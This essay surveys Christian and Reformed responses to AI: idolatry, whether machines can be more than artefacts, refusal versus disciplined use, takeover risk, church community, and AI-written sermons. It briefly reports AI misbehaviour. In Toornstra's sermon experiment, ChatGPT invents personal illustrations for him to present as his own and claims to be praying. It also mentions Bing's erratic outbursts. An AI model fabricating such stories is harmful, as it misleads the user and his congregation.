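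Douglas Wilson, a Reformed pastor in Idaho, is more alarmed than either. In *AI-dolatry*, he distinguishes idols that should be destroyed from those that should be demoted, depending on what they are for. When God told Gideon to pull down his father's altar to Baal, nothing about it was worth keeping. The apostle Paul also calls greed idolatry, but a repentant miser still has to handle money. Wilson puts AI in the same category as money. By the same reasoning, a program built to receive worship would belong with Baal, even if it ran on the same model as an accountant's assistant.

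Wilson doubts that churches can do the demoting while their worship is so weak. He also expects the singularity, the point at which AI outruns human control and understanding, to be "a lying spirit", a view close to Kingsnorth's. He reasons that a creature will bear the imprint of its sinful makers. But sinful makers might just produce a bad machine, and he doesn't explain where the demon comes from.

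There is no known response by VanderKlay to Schuurman, Graham or Wilson. Given his training, he may be inclined toward Schuurman's position, but this is an inference from his denomination.

### User, maker or machine

These writers disagree about where the danger comes from, and a small experiment by Wilson shows how hard it is to separate the possible sources. In *AI-dolatry*, he asked Grok to play the God of evangelical theology. It answered with a long, doctrinally orthodox speech in the first person and offered to drop the role whenever he liked. He then had it comfort a discouraged student as the Holy Spirit. Wilson was appalled that Grok, which refuses to help with crimes, would impersonate God.

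Wilson and the company that makes Grok are each partly responsible, because he typed the request and the company decided which requests Grok would refuse. We learn little about the machine from the experiment, since it did as he asked. If the company changed its rules and Grok began to refuse, that would suggest the maker's choices matter most in such cases. We can also use this kind of evidence to test Pageau's account of Mammon, since anyone can look at what companies spend, what they reward and how they design their products.

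Pageau said Microsoft's Bing chatbot was behaving like a psychotic ex, and he thought the company hadn't yet put the right constraints around it. Microsoft soon added some, and the behaviour largely stopped. This can't settle whether a spirit is involved. An engineer will conclude that the behaviour was a design fault, while a reader who shares Kingsnorth's suspicions may conclude that the engineers blocked a spirit's way in.

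### More than an artefact?

Schindler gives a reason to think that AI will always be an artefact. In Climbing Mount Sophia he cites the Christian creed, which calls the Son of God "begotten, not made". He argues that living things beget others and pass on a unity they already have, while a maker puts parts together. He doubts that anyone can assemble parts into the kind of unity that life and intelligence require. He also says that intelligence is a way of being before it is a way of acting, so a machine that acts intelligently may not be intelligent.

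Vervaeke replied that for a long time only living things could fly, yet nobody thinks a plane merely simulates flight, and engineers learned something about flight by building one. He added that developers no longer assemble AI systems piece by piece, because the systems organise themselves during training, and that a human body is a society of billions of living things. Schindler said that a plane still isn't a bird. Neither man persuaded the other, and Vervaeke was willing to leave it as a clash of intuitions.

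Evidence bears strongly on what machines can do, and the record since 2023 should make anyone cautious about listing things they will never do. It may eventually bear on Vervaeke's question too, if someone builds a machine that maintains itself and behaves differently as a result. It bears much less on Schindler's, because he could grant that machines have every ability and still deny that they have the inner unity.

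Schuurman's claim that AI can never be the image of God is even safer, provided he means that the image is a status God gave to human beings. Recent progress in AI has already been uncomfortable for Christians who think the image consists of reasoning or language. If it depends on God's decision instead, no benchmark result can refute the claim, but Christians can't expect unbelievers to find it convincing.

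### Refusal or disciplined use

Pageau, one of the Corner's strongest critics of AI, compares it to divination, but in Climbing Mount Sophia he says he has been playing with ChatGPT. He asks it for connections between two images, and it sometimes finds one he hadn't thought of. He compares this to gematria, the rabbinic practice of using the number values of letters to find hidden links in scripture. He thinks the tool works only for someone who already has insight and would produce gibberish for anyone else.

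Kingsnorth's side can reply that Pageau is unusual. Most people don't bring years of training in symbolism to a chatbot, and a rule has to suit ordinary users. Studies of screen habits or drinking might be a better guide here than theology, because they could show whether people who set limits on their use generally keep to them. Wilson's demotion would look realistic if they do, but if the limits usually wear away, refusal would look more sensible, at least for those at most risk.

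Other Christians refuse AI because they see it as a sign of the end. Wilson opens with the verse in Revelation about the mark of the beast and imagines a few fundamentalists in the hills of Arkansas as the only sane people left. In Voices with Vervaeke, Barton objects that Christians have tried to predict events from Revelation for 2,000 years and have never succeeded. He asks what would happen if Christ didn't return for another two million years. He says people who are sure of the ending stop thinking about what to do in the meantime. The objection applies less to Pageau, who uses Revelation as a pattern that can recur rather than a timetable.

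Even perfect data on habits would leave a question of faith unanswered. A Christian who thinks God made AI possible for people to develop will accept some risk in using it. One who thinks it serves a hostile power will refuse even harmless uses, as an early Christian might have refused to burn a pinch of incense to the emperor.

### Takeover and extinction

VanderKlay has no known statement on whether AI might take control from humanity or cause its extinction, though his archive is so large that he may well have made one. The closest known statement comes from his exchange with Vervaeke at Chino, where he rejected the assumption that God would never allow a catastrophe. But Vervaeke had been warning that people would lose their humanity, which could happen without extinction.

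Vervaeke takes the physical danger seriously. In Climbing Mount Sophia he says that machines might kill people without intending to, because they are indifferent to everything, and that giving them robotic bodies would make the problem far worse. But he thought it ridiculous to predict extinction within a year, or utopia, from a graph of one quantity going up. About ten months after his essay, he cited the world's survival as support for this view. That was a fair point against the one-year forecasts, but it is little evidence against longer ones, particularly as AI has improved so fast since. He also argued that intelligence must eventually reach diminishing returns, but admitted that nobody knows where the limit is.

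He pointed to nuclear weapons for reassurance, since they had frightened governments into restricting them. Schindler asked whether any country had ever decided its bombs were powerful enough and stopped improving them. Vervaeke mentioned the SALT treaties but conceded that governments had then found ways around them.

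## What churches and believers should do

VanderKlay gives churches a lot of advice about living through rapid change, but none of his known advice is about AI. Most of it is about bringing people together in person, where they can make commitments to each other and keep them. His advice has fairly clear implications for chatbots, though he isn't known to have drawn them.

### An ancient technology

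VanderKlay's May 2025 "Revillaging" episode has the phrase "ancient alien technology" in its title. If that phrase refers to the church, he is proposing that churches could rebuild something like village life for people who have lost it. The show notes link to a "parish manifesto" in the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy and to Midwestuary, a three-day conference in Chicago that August, which both fit that reading. He doesn't explain the word "technology" in the notes. He also links to a German festival talk whose title calls the church "alien technology", which suggests a church that has become foreign to the people living around it.

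The word is an odd choice for VanderKlay, because people normally use a technology to get something they want, and he dislikes that attitude. In Petersonsphere's *We Think We Want “Self Improvement”*, a speaker who is evidently VanderKlay complains that people with a modern outlook hear conversations like his and think "this will help me get what I want". He would presumably say the same about someone who joined a church to treat their loneliness. Perhaps he means that worship and parish life are practices that change people who didn't design them and may not understand them, but this is only a guess from a title.

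Ancient traditions can still change. Asked about his church in *Pastor Paul VanderKlay on the Christian Reformed Church* (Jacobsen, 2018), VanderKlay said that Christians maintain their traditions, adjust them, and sometimes abandon them and restore them later. He called this "thoroughly human without excluding the presence of God".

### Why people have to meet

VanderKlay made his clearest argument about screens in *Authority Is Always Meant to Be Call and Response*, a conversation with Pageau. A viewer watches VanderKlay's face up close, hears him describe the viewer's own troubles, and concludes that VanderKlay gets him. VanderKlay's reply was "I don't get you at all", because all he could see was a camera and a screen. He applied this to his own friendships too. He had met Vervaeke and Pageau only a handful of times by then, and he didn't count the hours he had spent listening to them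 as real knowledge of them. He warned that anyone who met him, Pageau or Peterson in person would be partly disappointed.

VanderKlay still called these technologies a blessing, but he complained that they give people the feeling of a relationship without the relationship, and that nobody can build a lasting community on that feeling. He gave the example of his wife, who taught the same class at a Waldorf school from first grade to eighth. She was strict, and the children would have done anything for her because she paid close attention to each of them and they could tell she wanted what was best for them. VanderKlay thinks Peterson did something similar on video by telling young men to clean their rooms and then weeping over them. But Peterson couldn't pay attention to each of them, and no one can do that for more than a limited number of people.

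Unlike a man on YouTube, a chatbot answers the person who is typing and may remember what she told it last month, so the complaint about one-way attention applies much less to it. VanderKlay makes a more relevant point in the same conversation when he says that a church depends on "making and keeping commitments", which he distinguishes from tyranny. A church member can promise to drive someone to chemotherapy on Thursday and then turn up, or fail to turn up and have to apologise. A chatbot can draft the rota of drivers, but it can't make and keep that promise itself. If VanderKlay's account of community is right, a lonely person who talks only to a chatbot has nobody who has promised her anything, however well the chatbot understands her.

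### How an Estuary group works

VanderKlay's practical answer is Estuary, which its question-and-answer page describes as a space where people with different beliefs can talk, "a sometimes wild and crazy place". The name refers to the place where a river meets the sea. VanderKlay developed Estuary with another pastor, John Van Donk, according to Boghossian, an atheist philosopher who has debated the limits of belief with him in London. It grew out of the Peterson meetups and an online chatroom called Bridges of Meaning, and its groups at first met mostly online. The question-and-answer page includes a joke that VanderKlay, the "law-and-order kind of guy", calls the format a protocol, while Van Donk prefers to call it an experience.

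At an Estuary meeting, newcomers first introduce themselves and say what brought them. Each person then mentions something that has been on their mind, which can be personal or intellectual, or says "pass". The group goes round the table again to look for common themes and settles on a topic to discuss. Evansville Estuary meets for about 90 minutes. Virginia Beach Estuary allows two hours and tells people that nobody comes with a prepared lesson. Some organisers split groups of more than eight. AI could come up, but only because somebody at the table was worried or excited about it.

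Estuary's *A Conversation Group for Everyone*, an invitation from one local group, says the groups attract people who are tired of shallow talk. It promises a place where people can speak without being attacked and "be known by name", and says participants often find that being taken seriously matters to them as much as the topic. Since this is an organiser's description, it's better evidence of what Estuary hopes for than of what usually happens. The Evansville group has 168 members on Meetup, but joining takes one click, so that figure doesn't show how many people attend.

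VanderKlay wants churches to go on doing what churches do, and he sees Estuary as a way to connect them with people who suspect that any church is a cult. Unlike a congregation, an Estuary group has no creed or sacraments, and a person can leave without breaking a promise. He would like people to form groups and commit themselves to them. He also wants to admonish churches, asking why no one imagines that a church would be a good place for this kind of conversation. This second aim is harder on his colleagues, since it implies that the newcomers are not the main problem. A congregation could respond simply by opening a room one evening a week and keeping the pastor from giving a talk.

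### Refuge and a shrinking church

VanderKlay expects people to come to churches whether or not churches improve. He told Sherven that the internet and the wider culture are "basically spreading the meaning crisis", and that people "are going to flee to the Church for refuge". He said this was already happening, even with people as embedded in modern culture as Peterson. Peterson is a doubtful example, because VanderKlay had called Peterson's connection with Christianity ambiguous. Blaming the internet, or at least blaming it alone, is also doubtful, since it brought VanderKlay most of the people he has helped.

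In the same interview he said that the fading of the New Atheists, the campaigning critics of religion from the 2000s, would not bring a time "when churches are wonderful and full". This is compatible with his prediction, because a congregation could gain ten refugees from the internet in a year and still shrink if fifteen old members died and five families moved away. National attendance figures alone couldn't confirm or refute the prediction. Testing it would require asking new arrivals why they came and comparing their answers over several years. VanderKlay offers no such data, so the prediction remains a pastor's impression, drawn from an audience that sought him out because it was already curious about church.

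His own church, Living Stones, doesn't seem to be filling with people seeking refuge. The topics listed in the notes to one of his Deep Talks interviews include "Why his church is in decline while his online influence keeps growing". The notes don't give his explanation, and none was found elsewhere. The closest is his remark to Jacobsen that "old saints die, or stay, or leave, new saints come", in a part of Sacramento he called a disposable suburb, but that explains turnover rather than decline. The decline doesn't disprove his prediction, since a listener in Leeds who decides to try church will go to one in Leeds and won't add to attendance at Living Stones.

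In Petersonsphere's *Tensions and blurred boundaries*, a conversation with Vervaeke that probably dates from spring 2022, VanderKlay said that on Saturdays he posts a video in which he talks through a rough draft of his sermon. One or two thousand people had watched the latest draft before 50 to 100 people heard the sermon. He said a pastor his age would normally move to a larger pulpit or a denominational post, and that a church had just written to express interest. He would turn down all such offers because the new possibilities online seemed closer to his calling. He also had "grave" concerns about the platforms, and he thought churches were "very much in denial" about how far the internet had disrupted them.

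VanderKlay's advice that a screen can't give people a community sits awkwardly with how much of his working life he has put into video. But he hasn't left the small church. He says in his channel description that he enjoys pastoring a small congregation "because I enjoy the people". He also travels to meet his audience, and in *CRCNA Synod 2026 First Thoughts* (Vander Klay, 2026) he advertised an Estuary weekend in Austin and events in Ireland and London. He seems to treat video as a way to find people and meeting in person as the goal. That is consistent with his advice, although it works only for those who come.

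### May a pastor use AI to write a sermon?

No statement by VanderKlay on this question was found, and it isn't known whether he uses AI in his own preparation. His Saturday drafts suggest he works out what he thinks by talking, and a finished manuscript from a chatbot would let him skip that work. Other pastors have answered the question directly.

One of them, Rob Toornstra, is a pastor in VanderKlay's denomination, the CRC, in Salem, Oregon. In a March 2026 column for The Banner, he described an experiment in which he told ChatGPT on a Saturday afternoon that he was desperate for a sermon. He asked for one that was Reformed, centred on Christ and based on the passage he planned to preach from 2 Peter 1. In under a minute he had four points, and he thought the result was pretty good. ChatGPT then offered to add personal illustrations. When he accepted, it made up stories as if they had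 happened to him, and he would have been lying to his congregation if he had preached them. It also told him that it was praying for the sermon to land with power.

Toornstra could have deleted the false stories, but his deeper objection is that using a chatbot reduces a sermon to a transfer of information, while the best sermons have first changed the preacher. He would rather hear a mediocre sermon that is the pastor's own than a polished one that isn't. In Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025), the theologian Brad East similarly says of the labour of study, "To me, the drudgery is part of the point."

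Other pastors find that AI makes their preparation better or faster. Bhutani (2026) watched Darrell Stetler II, who leads a Bible Methodist church in Oklahoma City, build a sermon on Proverbs from his own notes and several chatbots about 20 hours before he was due to preach. Stetler also runs a Facebook group of 500 pastors who are experimenting with the technology. OpenAI's *How pastor Ben Palka uses ChatGPT to deepen human connections* (2026), which advertises the company's own product, describes a Washington pastor who uses ChatGPT to get past writer's block and to think about how a passage may strike a young congregation. Some clergy told Michigan Public that AI can draw on far more sources than one person could, and that the hours it saves can go to counselling or sitting with the dying.

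That last argument is the strongest, but it depends on what pastors do with the hours they save. Stetler, one of ChatGPT's heaviest users, was still at his two monitors on Saturday afternoon, though one Saturday proves little and he may enjoy it. A pastor who uses AI to free time for visits can check his diary after three months to see whether he has made more.

Prichep (2025), in *Clergy grapple with the ethics of using AI to write sermons*, reports that Naomi Sease Carriker had AI write a sermon and decided not to preach it, but does use AI to start a draft or find a good ending. "Why wouldn't the Holy Spirit work through AI?" she asks. A Christian can hardly rule it out, since God speaks through a donkey in the book of Numbers. But the fact that God could work through AI doesn't show that churches should use it to write sermons.

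Toornstra's objection also goes a little too far, because it would rule out the official sermons that the Church of England issued in the sixteenth century. Clergy read them aloud because many couldn't preach, and the words had not come out of the reader's own struggle with the text. This was honest because everyone knew where the sermons came from, and bishops had approved them. The Heidelberg Catechism, which VanderKlay and Toornstra have both promised to uphold, is more demanding. Its Answer 98 rejects images as a way of teaching people who can't read, because God wants his people taught by "living preaching" and not by idols that can't even talk. A chatbot can talk, and a pastor who reads out its manuscript is alive, so the answer doesn't settle the case, but it makes it hard for a Reformed church to treat the preacher as only a means of delivering the sermon.

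A CRC pastor may use AI much as he uses a commentary. It can help him find sources that he then reads, test an outline, or notice that a point is confusing. He shouldn't preach a sermon he hasn't worked through himself, even if it is better than his own, and he shouldn't hide the help he had.

### Pastoral care

Paul Hoffman, an evangelical pastor in Rhode Island, asked Michigan Public whether AI knows about the miscarriage, the divorce or the abuse in a congregation. A pastor could type these details into a chatbot, but he would be sharing what a woman told him in confidence with a company she never chose to trust. The details that would make the chatbot's advice useful are often ones he has no right to share.

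Toornstra advises people never to use AI as a counsellor, and to go to a pastor, a trained counsellor or an older couple instead. This is good advice for anyone who has one of these, but less helpful to someone whose church has no pastor or whose pastor is the problem. A chatbot might at least help that person find someone to call.

Some Reformed Christians are building chatbots for spiritual guidance and questions of faith. Harry Plantinga, a professor at Calvin University, is designing one that acts as a spiritual director, a role in which one believer guides another's prayer. According to Broadview's *‘Remember, it lies to you’* (2026), a study group on centring prayer uses it, so at least those users also have each other. On a Christian Reformed Church (CRC) ministry website, a member of Crossroads Fellowship in West Des Moines describes an assistant he built from the creeds, the confessions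 and the CRC's official positions. He wants every CRC church to put one on its website because he thinks general chatbots mislead people about basic questions of faith. But he says such agents "should never replace humans" in long-term discipleship.

Michael Graham proposes a similar line in The Gospel Coalition's *How should churches use AI*. He would use AI for toil that isn't relational, where handing the work to a machine disrespects nobody. By that standard, a church could clearly use AI to format a policy but not to write a letter to a widow. Cases in between are harder, such as a birthday message to each of 300 members. A pastor who could never write 300 messages himself might think a generated one is better than none, but members will take it as a sign that he thought of them. If he didn't, he has deceived them in the way VanderKlay complained that screens do, and he would do better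 to write to ten people a week himself.

### What the denominations have decided

A search found no decision on AI by the CRC's synod. VanderKlay's notes on the 2026 synod link to its agenda but don't mention AI. Toornstra's column isn't church policy, since The Banner printed it in a forum for differing views.

CRC members have started to work out rules among themselves. In another discussion on the denomination's site, someone asked whether it was appropriate to use AI for orders of worship, policies and Sunday school colouring pages. One reply recommended Schuurman's talks and asked people to be open about any use of AI and to keep the human element in personal work. Another complained that AI had identified Lucifer with Satan, when the Bible means the king of Babylon. Calvin, the founder of the tradition, also read the passage this way and rejected the popular identification with Satan.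 A third participant asked ChatGPT and posted its answer, which included the statement that the CRC had no single official position. This may be correct, but ChatGPT's answer has no authority in the church.

The Presbyterian Church in America, another Reformed denomination, had a proposal in 2026 for a study committee on AI. No record of the outcome was found. Prichep reports that some denominations have issued guidelines that urge caution but avoid specifics because the technology changes so quickly. A CRC congregation doesn't have to wait for better guidelines. Its elders already supervise the preaching, so they can ask their pastor at the next meeting what he uses AI for and whether he has ever typed a member's name into it.
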